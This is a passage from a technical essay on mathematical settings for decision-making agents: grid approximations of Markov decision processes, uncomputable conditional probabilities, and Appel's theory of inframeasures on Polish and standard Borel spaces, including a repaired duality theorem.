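We can still use the finite theory on a continuous problem if a fine enough grid gives nearly the same answers. Saldi, Yüksel and Linder prove that such a grid exists for a large class of Markov decision processes. In such a process, the agent sees the current state x, chooses an action a, incurs a cost c(x, a), and moves to a random new state with distribution p(· | x, a).

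Their basic theorem assumes that the state and action spaces are compact, the cost is bounded and continuous, and p is weakly continuous. Weak continuity means that small changes in x and a produce small changes in the expected value of any bounded continuous function of the next state. They build the finite model in three steps.

1. Choose finitely many grid points so that every state lies within 1/n of one of them, and assign each state to its nearest grid point. This divides the states into small cells.
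2. Average the costs and transition probabilities over each cell.
3. Solve the resulting finite problem. In the original problem, take the action that the solution recommends for the cell containing the current state.

As the grid becomes finer, the discounted cost of this policy converges to the optimal cost, uniformly over all starting states. The proof uses compactness to show that the optimal cost is uniformly continuous, so it is nearly constant on small cells. With discounting, an error of size e at every step adds up to at most e/(1 − γ).

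A rate of convergence requires stronger assumptions. Suppose that the states lie in a compact subset of ℝᵈ and that moving the state by a distance r changes the cost by at most K₁r. Suppose also that it changes the distribution of the next state by at most K₂r in the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to be moved to turn one distribution into another. If γK₂ < 1, then Saldi and colleagues show that

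error ≤ C · n^(−1/d),

where n is now the total number of grid points and C depends on γ, K₁, K₂ and the shape of the state space. For a large class of problems, they also show that this rate has the best possible order.

The constant can be large. With states in [0,1], γ = 0.9 and K₁ = K₂ = 1, the formula gives C ≈ 65,000, so about 6.5 million points are needed to guarantee an error of at most 0.01. In a three-dimensional cube, the same guarantee requires more than 10²¹ points. A much coarser grid may work well in a particular problem, but a grid with m cells along each axis still has mᵈ cells in d dimensions. Ten sensors with 100 levels each have 10²⁰ joint readings, and a camera with a million pixels and 256 levels per pixel has about 10^2,400,000 possible images.

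A set of 10^2,400,000 images is still finite, so the existence proofs still hold. Its size matters for computation, because a program cannot go through the images one by one and has to use the fact that similar images usually call for similar actions. A metric records which images are similar, information that a bare alphabet lacks.

Actions can be placed on a grid too, because they form a compact space. Saldi, Linder and Yüksel (2013), in *Quantized Stationary Control Policies in Markov Decision Processes*, bounded the performance lost when a policy has to be stored in a finite number of bits. Kara, Saldi and Yüksel (2021), in *Q-Learning for MDPs with General Spaces*, extended the method to an agent that does not know p and learns the cost of each action from experience.

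The state space need not be compact, either. For a robot that can move anywhere along a line, Saldi and colleagues take a large compact region and merge everything outside it into a single extra state. They then apply the compact theorem and let the region grow. The costs of the resulting policies converge to the optimum at every starting point, provided that distant states contribute little to the expected cost. This helps the case for compact spaces because a theorist can treat an unbounded problem as a limit of compact ones, although stating and proving the result still requires the non-compact space.

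All these theorems depend on continuity. Suppose a lock opens only when a dial between 0 and 1 is set to exactly 1/π. A grid of fractions never includes that setting, so an agent restricted to the grid never gets the reward, however fine the grid is. Real locks have some tolerance, but rewards in real problems can still jump, as at the edge of a cliff, and a grid cell that straddles the edge averages safe and unsafe states together.

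When the agent minimises its long-run average cost instead of a discounted cost, the theorem requires continuity in total variation, a stricter condition that compares the probabilities of all events. This condition rules out a robot that moves exactly to the commanded position, because two point masses at different positions are as far apart as possible in total variation, however close the positions are.

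### When the agent cannot see the state

A robot usually gets only partial information about its state. Control theorists model this situation as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The standard method replaces the hidden state with the agent's *belief*, its probability distribution over hidden states given the history. *Recursive Filtering and Stochastic Control under Finite Partition-Based Observations* (2026) reviews this method and finite approximations to it, which go back at least to Sondik's work in 1978.

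Even with finitely many states, actions and observations, the space of beliefs is continuous. With three hidden states, for example, a belief is a point in a triangle. However, the space of beliefs is compact whenever the space of hidden states is, so the grid methods still apply.

*SLAM as a Stochastic Control Problem with Partial Information* (2026) applies them to a robot that has to map its surroundings while working out where it is. It replaces the compact action space with a finite grid and divides the observation and state spaces into finitely many cells. Beliefs over the resulting m states form a simplex, a higher-dimensional version of the triangle. *Near Optimal Finite Model POMDP Approximation of Controlled Diffusion with Partial Information* (2026) treats systems that move randomly in continuous time, and puts actions, beliefs and measurements on grids. Both approximations rely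 heavily on continuity, and the grid for beliefs can be far larger than the grid for states.

An agent can avoid a grid of beliefs by remembering only its last m actions and observations, if older ones stop mattering. *Model-Based Learning of Near-Optimal Finite-Window Policies in POMDPs* (2026) relies on a condition called filter stability. When two agents with different beliefs take the same action and receive the same observation, their beliefs must move closer together by at least a fixed proportion. The error from forgetting older events then shrinks exponentially with m. Noisy observations can produce this effect, and so can random state changes that make the current state depend little on earlier ones.

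The condition fails for a robot that hears a door code once and needs it a month later. The number of possible windows also grows quickly with their length. With 4 actions and 100 readings, there are about 10¹³ windows of length 5.

*Finite Memory Belief Approximation for Optimal Control* (2026) bounds the average error under a given policy, which is a weaker standard than requiring a good approximation after every possible history. This bound also shrinks exponentially as the memory gets longer. The paper argues that a uniform requirement would demand accuracy even along extremely rare histories. That argument is reasonable for an agent that minimises expected cost, but a maximin agent has less reason to accept it, because a history that is rare under one distribution in its credal set may be common under another.

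### Conditional probabilities that no program can compute

Computability provides another argument for finite precision. Nathanael Ackerman, Cameron Freer and Daniel Roy proved that a computer can generate some pairs of random numbers in [0,1] to any accuracy even though no program can compute the conditional distribution of one number given the other. Their proof encodes the halting problem, the question of which programs eventually stop. Alan Turing proved that no program can answer this question in every case.

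A simplified version of their construction numbers all programs and picks program n with probability 2⁻ⁿ, for n = 1, 2, 3, …. Let N be the number of the chosen program. The binary digits of a second number, X, are generated by tossing a fair coin for each digit, except that if program N halts at step k, the k-th digit is 0 with probability 2/3. A computer can produce as many digits of X as required, because it only has to run program N for k steps before generating digit k. Encoding N as 2⁻ᴺ places both variables in [0,1].

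Now suppose that an agent observes X = x exactly and wants the probability of each N. If program n never halts, X is uniformly distributed given N = n, so its density is 1. If program n halts at step k, the density is 4/3 where the k-th digit is 0 and 2/3 where it is 1. Let program m be one that is known never to halt. By Bayes' rule,

2^(n−m) · P(N = n | X = x) / P(N = m | X = x)

equals 1 if program n never halts, and 4/3 or 2/3 if it does, for almost every x. A program that computed these conditional probabilities accurately enough could therefore solve the halting problem. It could generate x by tossing coins, and randomness gives no way round Turing's result. Any yes-or-no question that a randomised program answers correctly with probability 1 can also be answered by an ordinary program.

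The difficulty disappears if the agent sees only the first k digits of X. Every possible reading then has positive probability, and running each program for k steps is enough to compare them, because a program that halts later doesn't affect the reading.

Smooth noise works too. Suppose the agent observes Y = X + E, where the error E is independent of N and X and has a computable, bounded and continuous density g. Then

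P(N = n | Y = y) = E[1{N = n} g(y − X)] / E[g(y − X)],

where 1{N = n} is 1 if N = n and 0 otherwise. A computer can approximate both expected values to any accuracy, so it can also approximate the ratio wherever the denominator is positive. If a program halts very late, it affects only a distant digit of X, and the noise almost entirely hides the change.

Ackerman, Freer and Roy's result is a reason to avoid noiseless readings of unlimited precision. It does not favour compact spaces over other Polish spaces, since both random numbers in their example lie in the compact interval [0,1]. It also gives no reason to avoid unbounded readings with ordinary errors. For example, a thermometer whose error follows a bell-shaped curve can in principle report any real number, and its noise is smooth enough for the formula to work.

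### Caps and updates

The argument from real sensors is strongest when the exact limits of the instrument do not affect the decision. Under maximin, they can. Suppose an agent can take a guaranteed reward of 0.01 or a reward of 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of messages in a queue and every distribution of n is possible. If the counter stops at 50, the worst case of the second option is 1/51, or about 0.02, and the agent chooses it. If the counter stops at 1,000, the worst case is about 0.001 and the agent takes the guaranteed reward. A cap ensures that a worst case exists, but the choice in this example depends on the cap's value. That dependence is appropriate if the limit is a real property of the queue, but arbitrary if the theorist added the cap only to make the space compact.

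Some operations that an agent may need also turn a compact space into a non-compact one. With a finite alphabet, ordinary updating on a finite history keeps the space compact, because the histories that continue it form a closed subset of a compact space. But if a bird learns that it will find seeds at some point, the histories that remain possible do not form a compact space, since histories in which it first finds seeds at step 1, 2, 3, … converge to one in which it never does. A theory that defines beliefs on such spaces has to cover non-compact spaces, as Vanessa and Diffractor did in *Less Basic Inframeasure Theory*.

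## The case for Polish spaces with continuous expectations

In December 2020 Appel, writing up joint work with Kosoy, gave two reasons for extending inframeasures from compact spaces to Polish ones. First, the compact theory does not cover beliefs over ℕ, ℝ or the spaces of probability distributions on them. Second, updating can turn a compact space into a non-compact one, as in the example of the bird that learns it will find seeds.

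### Updating on an open set

In this theory, evidence takes the form of a continuous function L from X to [0,1], where L(x) is the probability of the observation if x is the true state. As the earlier example of the coin showed, the agent also has to remember what it would have earned without the observation. Let g(x) be that reward and f(x) the reward after the observation. If ψ is the agent's worst-case expectation beforehand, its updated expectation is

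ψ′(f) = [ψ(Lf + (1 − L)g) − ψ((1 − L)g)] / [ψ(L + (1 − L)g) − ψ((1 − L)g)].

The subtraction and division ensure that a constant reward of 0 is still worth 0 and a constant reward of 1 is still worth 1.

The choice of g can matter a lot. Suppose an alarm sounds with probability 0.9 under one distribution and 0.1 under another, and the expected reward after the alarm is 0.2 under the first and 0.8 under the second. If silence brings a reward of 0 (g = 0), the overall expected rewards are 0.18 and 0.08, so the second distribution is worse and ψ′(f) = 0.08/0.1 = 0.8. If silence brings a reward of 1 (g = 1), they are 0.28 and 0.98, so the first distribution is worse and ψ′(f) = (0.28 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.1) = 0.2. Appel prefers g = 1 for an agent that no longer cares about the silent case, because the worst case then tends to come from distributions that made the alarm likely.

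After the observation, states with likelihood L(x) = 0 are impossible. The remaining states form an open set because L is continuous. For example, suppose an object's position x can be anywhere in [0,1], and an alarm sounds with probability x. Once the alarm has sounded, the possible positions are (0,1]. This set is not compact, because the sequence 1, ½, ⅓, … converges to 0, which is outside it.

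The compact theory dealt with this by putting the boundary point 0 back. But the agent can then evaluate only rewards that are also continuous at 0, and some natural quantities are not. Suppose the alarm also depends on a fair coin, and sounds with probability x(1 + sin(1/x))/2 after heads and x(1 − sin(1/x))/2 after tails. Both probabilities tend to 0 as x does, so they extend continuously to [0,1]. Given the alarm and the position x, however, the probability of heads is (1 + sin(1/x))/2, which oscillates between 0 and 1 ever faster as x approaches 0. It is continuous on (0,1] but has no continuous extension to 0. This does not cause a problem for the update, which multiplies the oscillating probability by a likelihood that tends to 0.

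Polish spaces make the boundary point unnecessary, because the surviving open set is itself Polish. Appel's version of the earlier change of metric uses the likelihood in place of the distance to the excluded points. With the original complete metric d capped at 1, it is

d_L(x, y) = d(x, y) · min(1/L(x), 1/L(y)) + |1/L(x) − 1/L(y)|.

When L(x) = x, the points 1/n and 1/(n + 1) are at distance 1 + 1/(n + 1), so the terms of 1, ½, ⅓, … no longer get close to one another. In general, d_L is at least as large as d because L never exceeds 1, so a sequence whose terms get arbitrarily close to one another under d_L has a limit x in the original space. The second term of the metric keeps 1/L bounded along the sequence, so L(x) is positive and x survives the update. The two metrics have the same open sets because L is almost constant near any surviving point.

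Requiring L to be continuous limits what an agent can learn. The event that a bird finds seeds at some point is open, but its indicator function jumps from 1 to 0 at the history without seeds, so the agent cannot update on it. The agent can update on a signal that occurs with probability 2⁻ᵗ when the first seeds come at step t, and this signal also rules out the history without seeds. Similarly, an agent with readings in [0,1] cannot update on "the reading exceeds 0.9", only on an alarm whose probability rises continuously around 0.9. Few physical thresholds are perfectly sharp, so this is a small loss for models of real instruments.

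### Compact almost-support

Many proofs about inframeasures on compact spaces use compactness directly. To recover these arguments on a Polish space, Appel requires that a belief depend almost entirely on what happens in some compact set. In its current form, the condition is that for every error ε > 0 and every bound b > 0 there is a compact set C ⊆ X such that

|ψ(f) − ψ(f′)| ≤ ε

whenever f and f′ agree on C and neither exceeds b in absolute value. This is compact almost-support. For a single probability distribution it follows from tightness.

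Suppose an agent knows that a reading is normally distributed with variance 1 and a mean somewhere in [−1,1]. The probability of a reading outside [−4,4] is greatest when the mean is 1 or −1. One end of the interval is then three standard deviations from the mean and the other is five, so this probability is about 0.00135. If two reward functions with values in [0,1] agree on [−4,4], their expected values differ by at most this probability under each of these distributions, and therefore so do their worst-case expectations. A wide enough interval makes the difference as small as desired.

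If the mean can be any real number, no compact set works. Every compact set of real numbers lies in some interval [−r, r], and two rewards that agree on that interval can have worst-case expectations that differ by 1. A reward that is always 1 has a worst-case expectation of 1. A reward that is 1 on [−r, r] and falls to 0 by r + 1 on either side has a worst-case expectation of 0, because the mean can be arbitrarily far away.

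By Prokhorov's theorem, compact almost-support for a credal set amounts to compactness of the set itself, and this compactness guarantees that a worst distribution exists. However, the condition prevents an agent from being completely ignorant about an unbounded quantity. This restriction affects the hypotheses that motivated infra-Bayesianism. The hypothesis "every other bit is 0" places no constraint on the remaining bits, and its credal set is compact because bits take only two values. The hypothesis "every other count is 0" fails the condition because the remaining counts are unconstrained and can be arbitrarily large.

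An agent can still be very uncertain. For instance, it might believe that with probability 2⁻ⁿ, for n = 1, 2, 3, …, the mean of its reading lies somewhere in [−n, n], and have no further opinion about where. Every real number remains possible as a mean. For rewards in [0,1], their values on [−13,13] determine the worst-case expectation to within 0.0024. The cases up to n = 10 contribute at most 0.00135 to this error, and the remaining cases, which have total probability 2⁻¹⁰, contribute less than 0.001.

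A theorist could also make ℕ compact by adding a point at infinity, which would allow complete ignorance. But a continuous reward on the enlarged space must approach a limit as the count grows, which excludes a reward that depends only on whether the count is even.

The bound b was missing from the 2020 version of the condition, which instead required |ψ(f) − ψ(f′)| to be at most ε times the largest difference between f and f′. The following belief about a count n shows why that was too strict:

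ψ(f) = min { f(n) + n : n ∈ ℕ }.

One can think of an adversary who chooses the count n but has to pay the agent n. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the adversary gains nothing by choosing a count above 2, so the set {0, 1, 2} determines ψ(f) exactly. For rewards between −b and b, the counts up to 2b are enough. No finite set works for all bounds at once, because the adversary will pay for a distant count if the agent's loss there is large enough. The 2020 condition excluded this reasonable belief.

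Updating also fits the condition well. Return to the alarm that sounds with probability x, and let the agent be completely ignorant of x in [0,1] beforehand. With g = 1, its updated expectation is

ψ′(f) = inf { x f(x) + (1 − x) : 0 < x ≤ 1 }.

Each position x contributes a measure of mass x and a constant 1 − x, so the result is an inframeasure that no credal set can represent. If two rewards bounded by b agree on [δ, 1], a compact subset of (0,1], they differ by at most 2b elsewhere. The likelihood x is below δ there, so the updated expectations differ by at most 2bδ, and the missing boundary point 0 has little effect.

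### A gap in the duality proof

Infra-Bayesian theory describes an inframeasure in two ways. One is a function ψ that assigns a worst-case expectation to each bounded continuous reward. The other is the earlier description by pairs (m, b) of a measure and a non-negative constant:

ψ(f) = inf { m(f) + b : (m, b) in the set },

where m(f) is the integral of f under m. Appel calls the theorem that links the two descriptions the fundamental theorem of inframeasures. Without it, a function that looks like a worst-case expectation might not be the worst case over any set of measures.

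The proof starts from the fact that, under suitable continuity conditions, a concave function is the lower envelope of the affine functions above it, just as a dome is the lower envelope of its tangent planes. Each affine function is a linear function of the reward plus a constant. If every such linear function is the integral under some measure, the affine functions are exactly the required pairs of a measure and a constant.

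On a compact space, this last step is a classical theorem of Riesz. On ℕ, it fails if the distance between two rewards is the largest gap between their values, which is the distance Appel used in 2020. Some continuous linear functions, called generalised limits, then assign a value to every bounded sequence and agree with the ordinary limit whenever it exists. A generalised limit gives each number weight 0 and all of ℕ weight 1. A countably additive measure cannot do this, but Appel treated all continuous linear functions as such measures in the 2020 proof.

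Appel found the error through an example on ℕ, the functional

ψ(f) = liminf f(n),

which is the lowest value that f keeps approaching as n grows. It satisfies the four basic conditions on an inframeasure:

- ψ(pf + (1 − p)f′) ≥ pψ(f) + (1 − p)ψ(f′) for every p between 0 and 1, so it is concave.
- A reward that is at least as high everywhere has at least as high a value.
- ψ(0) ≥ 0.
- If two rewards differ by at most r everywhere, their values differ by at most r.

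Nevertheless, ψ is not a worst case over measures. Let f_k be 0 at the numbers up to k and 1 afterwards. As k grows, f_k decreases to 0 at every point, but ψ(f_k) = 1 for every k. Suppose ψ came from a set of pairs (m, b). Since ψ(0) = 0, some pair would have b below ½. For that pair, m(f_k) is the mass that m gives to the numbers above k, which tends to 0 because m is countably additive. So for large k, m(f_k) + b would be below 1, and ψ(f_k) would be too, which contradicts ψ(f_k) = 1.

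This functional lacks compact almost-support, because changing a reward outside a finite set can change its liminf completely. The example is therefore consistent with the 2020 theorem, which assumes compact almost-support, but it refutes the proof's claim that this step needs only continuity and concavity.

Appel published a repaired version in 2022. A functional ψ that satisfies the four basic conditions is a worst case over pairs (m, b) if and only if ψ(f_k) tends to ψ(f) whenever continuous rewards f₁ ≥ f₂ ≥ … decrease pointwise to a bounded continuous reward f. This condition is necessary because m(f_k) + b decreases to m(f) + b for each pair, and the infimum over k and the infimum over pairs can be taken in either order. Sufficiency is harder to prove.

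### Continuity in the strict topology

The repair depended on a different notion of convergence for reward functions. Bounded continuous functions f_n converge *strictly* to f if they share a bound and converge uniformly to f on every compact set. On ℕ, the functions f_k above converge strictly to 0, although each has maximum 1. The liminf functional is therefore discontinuous under strict convergence, as required if only genuine worst cases are to count as continuous.

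Appel motivates this choice by requiring that if distributions μ_n converge to μ and rewards f_n converge to f, then the expected value of f_n under μ_n converges to the expected value of f under μ. Weaker kinds of convergence do not ensure this.

Without the common bound, the requirement can fail. For example, let f_n equal n at the count n and 0 elsewhere. On any finite set, these rewards are eventually 0. Let μ_n give the count n probability 1/n and the count 0 the remaining probability, so that μ_n converges to certainty of 0. The expected reward is still 1 for every n. Pointwise convergence is not enough either. On [0,1], a narrow spike of height 1 at 1/n converges to 0 at every point if its width shrinks quickly enough, but the reward for an object exactly at 1/n is always 1. Strict convergence excludes both cases and is the weakest kind of convergence that meets the requirement.

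The corresponding topology on bounded continuous functions is the *strict topology*, and its continuous linear functions are exactly the integrals under finite signed measures. Generalised limits are no longer continuous, so the tangent-plane argument works again.

For functionals that satisfy the four basic conditions, Appel's main theorem shows that the following are equivalent:

1. ψ is continuous in the strict topology.
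2. ψ has compact almost-support, in the amended form with the bound b.
3. ψ is a worst case over pairs (m, b), and it respects increasing limits as well as decreasing ones.
4. ψ is a worst case over pairs (m, b), and for every bound on b, the minimal pairs within that bound lie in a compact set. A pair is minimal if lowering its constant would take it out of the set.

Part of the link between the first two conditions has a short proof. Let f_n converge strictly to f with common bound b, and let C be the compact set for ε and b. For large n, f_n and f differ by at most ε on C. Let g be the sum of f and the difference f_n − f truncated to [−ε, ε]. Then g agrees with f_n on C and lies between f and f_n everywhere, so compact almost-support implies that ψ(g) is within ε of ψ(f_n). Since g is also within ε of f everywhere, ψ(g) is within ε of ψ(f). Hence ψ(f_n) and ψ(f) differ by at most 2ε.

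This shows that ψ preserves the limits of strictly convergent sequences, which is slightly weaker than continuity. The strict topology is complicated enough that sequences may not describe it completely, and Appel suspected that some functionals preserve the limits of all convergent sequences without being continuous. By the theorem, this cannot happen for a worst case over pairs.

The table applies the conditions to four beliefs about a count.

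| Belief about the count n | Value of a reward f | Respects decreasing limits? | Respects increasing limits? | Compact almost-support? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One distribution μ | E_μ[f] | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Any count, with a payment of n | min (f(n) + n) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Any count, without payment | inf f(n) | Yes | No | No |
| Only the long run matters | liminf f(n) | No | No | No |

In the third row, rewards that are 1 up to k and 0 afterwards increase to the constant 1 as k grows, but each has a worst case of 0. Complete ignorance about a count is still a worst case over measures, and continuity fails only because the set of measures is too large.

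The best argument for this setting is the theorem that compact almost-support is equivalent to continuity of the agent's expectations. Appel originally introduced compact almost-support as a technical patch to make proofs work. The requirement behind strict convergence is that expected values vary continuously with the distribution and the reward together. This requirement does not involve compact sets, which answers the objection that the result is built in because the definition of strict convergence does involve them.

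### Spaces of beliefs and kernels

The probability distributions on a Polish space form another Polish space, and Appel's 2022 theory extends this to inframeasures whose expectations can be any real numbers. The distance between two of them is

d(ψ, φ) = sup |ψ(f) − φ(f)| / max(1, Lip(f), ‖f‖²),

where the supremum is over bounded continuous rewards f, ‖f‖ is the largest absolute value of f, and Lip(f) is the steepest rate at which f changes. Two inframeasures are close if they nearly agree on all rewards that are neither too large nor too steep.

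Dividing by ‖f‖² instead of ‖f‖ changes which beliefs converge. Let ψ be the belief about a count in which the adversary incurs a penalty of n for choosing the count n, and let ψ_N be the same belief with counts capped at N. For any given reward f, ψ_N(f) equals ψ(f) once N is large enough. The distance between ψ_N and ψ is 1/(N + 1) for N ≥ 1, so ψ_N converges to ψ. The 2020 metric divided by ‖f‖, which left the distance at 1 or more for every N, because ψ_N and ψ always differ on some very large rewards.

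The inframeasures on a Polish space, together with one extra element for contradictory beliefs, form a Polish space under the new distance. If the original space is compact, so is the space of inframeasures. The extra element gives every reward the value +∞ and corresponds to the empty set of pairs. An agent reaches it by combining two hypotheses that cannot both be true.

Prokhorov's theorem on compactness generalises to inframeasures. A closed set of inframeasures with a common upper bound on ψ(0) is compact exactly when, for each ε and b, a single compact set is an almost-support for all of them. For example, this condition holds for the normal distributions with means in [−1,1] but not for those with arbitrary means.

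The theory of kernels became simpler too. An infrakernel assigns each input an inframeasure instead of a distribution. The 2020 definition had three conditions, including a shared almost-support for all the inputs in any compact set, and together they did not quite amount to continuity. In the 2022 theory, well-behaved kernels are the bounded continuous functions from inputs to inframeasures, where bounded means that the value of the zero reward has an upper limit.

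A robot moves along a line. Its next position is normally distributed with variance 1 and a mean anywhere within distance 1 of its current position x. The worst-case expectation of any bounded continuous reward changes continuously with x, and the zero reward always has the value 0. For current positions in [−r, r], the interval [−r − 4, r + 4] contains all but at most 0.00135 of the probability under every allowed distribution. This shared interval is an instance of the condition that had to be stated separately in the 2020 definition.

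Agents need kernels to build beliefs about whole histories. Appel proved a counterpart to Ionescu-Tulcea's theorem for kernels that assign the value c to every constant reward c, as kernels made of credal sets do. To find the value of a reward that depends on an infinite history, we first choose a non-empty compact set of possible readings for each step. We then assume the worst readings from these sets after step n, compute the worst-case expectation over the first n steps, and let n grow. The limit does not depend on which compact sets we choose, so we could even set all the later readings to 0. This independence is plausible for rewards between 0 and 1 discounted by a factor γ per step, because the readings after step n can change the total by only about γⁿ.

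The reverse operation, splitting a belief about two quantities into a belief about the first and a kernel for the second, is less reliable than for ordinary probabilities. Suppose an agent will see a fair coin and then a bit, and knows only that the bit is independent of the coin. If it receives a reward of 1 when the bit matches the coin, its expected reward is ½ under every distribution in its credal set. A kernel would have to allow both values of the bit after heads and both after tails, so in the worst case the bit would never match and the expected reward would be 0. Appel showed that every credal set has a smallest enlargement that does split, but enlarging the set can make the agent more pessimistic, as it does here. The example has only four outcomes, so the difficulty does not come from leaving compact spaces. Beliefs built from kernels keep that form when the agent updates them.

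### Rewards with jumps

The most visible restriction of this setting is that only continuous rewards have expectations, which excludes a reward that is 1 when a reading exceeds 0.9 and 0 otherwise. Appel considered allowing all bounded measurable rewards but decided against it because the duality theorem would then require measures that are only finitely additive, with the same strange behaviour as generalised limits. One can still integrate a discontinuous reward under each measure in a given set and take the infimum, but the theorems above no longer apply to the result. One can also sometimes change the topology to make a particular reward continuous, a technique that belongs to the standard Borel setting.

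Domain theory offers a partial remedy. It gives meanings to computer programs by ordering partial results by how much information they contain. In 2021 Appel developed a version of inframeasures for domain theory in which functions need only be lower semicontinuous, meaning their value at a limit can be lower than the values leading up to it, but not higher. The reward "1 if the bird ever finds seeds" has this property, since it only jumps downwards at a limit. At first there was no guarantee that an inframeasure on a domain matched any set of pairs, but in 2022 Appel proved the duality theorem for a broad class of domains by adapting Walter Roth's work on cones.

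The same one-sided continuity is useful for kernels on Polish spaces, where it lets an agent's ignorance suddenly increase at a limit but not suddenly decrease. The hypotheses "the reading is exactly 0.5" and "the reading is exactly 0.5 + 1/n", which caused trouble for the infra-Bayesian logic, are acceptable under this condition. Combining them gives every reward f the value +∞ for each n, and the value drops to f(0.5) in the limit.

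### Open questions and unpublished proofs

Rewards in many decision problems lie between 0 and 1, and one can define inframeasures for these rewards alone, with expectations also between 0 and 1. Appel's duality theorem still holds for these inframeasures, and strict continuity is still equivalent to being a worst case that respects increasing limits, but some of the other equivalences fail. Appel could not determine whether these inframeasures form a Polish space, because the argument that a Cauchy sequence converges to an inframeasure does not apply to them.

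They do if the underlying space is compact, or if we admit only inframeasures in which the mass of the measure and the constant add up to 1 in every minimal pair, as x and 1 − x did in the alarm example. Credal sets have this property, and updating with g = 1 preserves it. The gap may therefore matter little for an agent that starts with a credal set and always updates with g = 1.

A more serious reservation is that the proofs of the theorems may not be public. In a 2022 account, Appel states and explains the results in about 15 pages and offers another 115 pages of proofs on request. As of May 2026, the LessWrong index *Infra-Bayesianism* included several posts of proofs for other parts of the theory, but none containing these proofs or describing a computer-checked version. The index also omits the posts of proofs that accompany the 2020 theory, so the proofs of these theorems may have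 appeared elsewhere.

Readers can work out some of the theory themselves. *Infra-Exercises, Part 1* (Diffractor, Parker and Garrod, 2022) begins a set of exercises for people who want to learn to write their own proofs about inframeasures. The liminf example and the easy directions of the duality and continuity theorems need only the short arguments given above. The converse directions, and the result that inframeasures form a Polish space, are harder to check without the full proofs. The 2020 version's proof of the same duality theorem contained an error that went unnoticed, which is a good reason to make the newer proofs public.

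## The case for standard Borel spaces with measurable policies

Many control problems have discontinuous rewards or dynamics. If a warehouse pays a fixed delivery fee for every order, its cost jumps when the order size rises above zero. A robot that stops at the edge of a step ends up somewhere very different from one that rolls a millimetre further. The Polish-space theory defines expectations only for continuous rewards, so it can handle such problems only indirectly, if at all.

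Since David Blackwell's work in the 1960s, control theorists have had the alternative of assuming only that rewards, dynamics and policies are measurable. *Alternative Theoretical Frameworks for Finite Horizon Discrete-Time Stochastic Optimal Control* (Shreve and Bertsekas, 1978) compares this approach with two more restrictive ones. One allows only countably many random outcomes, which removes the difficulties of measure theory. The other requires compactness and a one-sided form of continuity. Control theorists usually minimise costs, which are negative rewards, so their theorems also apply to rewards with the signs reversed.

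### One reading and an infinite stream of bits

By Kuratowski's isomorphism theorem, all uncountable standard Borel spaces have the same measurable structure. For any two of them, there is a one-to-one correspondence between their points that maps measurable sets to measurable sets in both directions.

One reading in [0,1] is equivalent, for measurability purposes, to an infinite stream of bits. Binary expansion gives the correspondence except at the countably many numbers that have two expansions, and redefining the map there makes it one-to-one.

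1. Send the stream b₁b₂b₃… to the number b₁/2 + b₂/4 + b₃/8 + ….
2. Every number in [0,1] comes from some stream, but a few come from two. For example, ½ comes from both 1000… and 0111…. This happens only for fractions of the form k/2ⁿ, whose streams end in repeated 0s or repeated 1s.
3. Set aside all such fractions, including 0 and 1, and all such streams. The formula matches the remaining numbers and streams one to one.
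4. Both of the sets put aside are countably infinite, so their members can be paired off in any order.

The correspondence is measurable in both directions. Apart from countably many points, the event "the n-th bit is 1" corresponds to a finite union of intervals, and any countable set is Borel. We can also interleave countably many bit streams into one. An infinite history of readings therefore has the same measurable structure as a single reading.

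Because of this equivalence, a theorem that involves only measurable sets needs a proof only for [0,1]. But the equivalence does not reduce continuous observations to a finite alphabet. An agent that reads a number receives its whole bit stream at once, whereas an agent with a binary alphabet receives one bit per step. After ten steps, the binary agent has at most 1,024 possible observation sequences, while the other agent has uncountably many. The correspondence also does not preserve closeness, since readings just below and just above ½ have streams that begin 0111 and 1000.

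### Making a jump continuous

If only the measurable sets matter, a theorist can choose whichever topology is convenient. Suppose the reward for a reading x in [0,1] is 0 below some threshold c and 1 from c upwards. This reward becomes continuous if we declare [c,1] to be open. The space then consists of two separate pieces, [0,c) and [c,1]. It has the same Borel sets, because [c,1] was already Borel, and it is Polish, because a change of metric makes [0,c) complete. But it is no longer compact. The readings c − 1/n used to converge to c and now have no limit.

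The same method works for every Borel reward on a Polish space. We can make a closed set C open as well by treating the space as the disjoint union of C and its complement, which is Polish because both pieces are. Repeating this step and combining countably many of the resulting topologies makes any Borel set open. A reward f becomes continuous once the sets where f > q and where f < q are open for every rational number q, and we can make all of these sets open together because there are only countably many.

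If the original space is a compact metric space, a new topology that keeps all the old open sets and adds more cannot be compact. In the example, adding a point for "just below c" would restore compactness, but no reading corresponds to that point.

The change makes one reward continuous, but it also affects which beliefs the Polish-space theory accepts. With the usual topology on [0,1], the theory allows an agent to be completely ignorant of the reading. After the change, the theory no longer accepts this belief, because it lacks compact almost-support. Every compact set now misses the readings in some interval just below c.

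### An optimal value that is not Borel

Dropping continuity causes trouble when the agent chooses its action. Suppose it observes x in [0,1], chooses y in [0,1], and earns 1 if the pair (x, y) lies in a Borel set B and 0 otherwise. The best it can do after observing x is

v(x) = sup { r(x, y) : y ∈ [0,1] },

which is 1 if some y puts the pair in B and 0 if none does. The observations with v(x) = 1 form the projection of B onto the x-axis. As Light (2023) explains in *The Principle of Optimality in Dynamic Programming*, Blackwell pointed out in 1965 that this projection need not be a Borel set, so the optimal value need not be a Borel function even though the reward is.

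For example, suppose the observation is a complete map of an infinite maze. Each junction has corridors numbered 0, 1, 2, …, some of them blocked, and the action is an infinite list of corridor numbers. The agent earns 1 if its route never meets a blocked corridor. The map consists of countably many bits, one for each finite route, so by the isomorphism theorem we can encode it as a number in [0,1]. We can encode the action the same way. The set B of successful map-action pairs is Borel, because success means that the first n corridors are open for every n, but the set of mazes that contain an endless route is not Borel.

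The proof is a diagonal argument. Consider rules that turn a bit stream w into a maze, where the first n bits of w determine which routes of length n are open. Such a rule consists of countably many yes-or-no choices, so a bit stream can encode it. Every set of bit streams that is a projection of a Borel set has the form "all w that a certain rule turns into a maze with an endless route". Let D be the set of streams w for which the rule encoded by w, applied to w, produces a maze with an endless route. If the mazes with endless routes formed a Borel set, D and its complement would be Borel too. The complement would then have the form above for the rule encoded by some stream u. So u would belong to the complement exactly when that rule, applied to u, produced a maze with an endless route. But this is also the condition for u to belong to D, which is a contradiction.

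The example works only if a junction can have infinitely many corridors. If every junction has at most ten, a maze has an endless route exactly when it has open routes of every finite length. This gives countably many conditions, each involving finitely many bits, so the set of mazes with an endless route is Borel. Limiting the number of corridors makes the space of actions compact.

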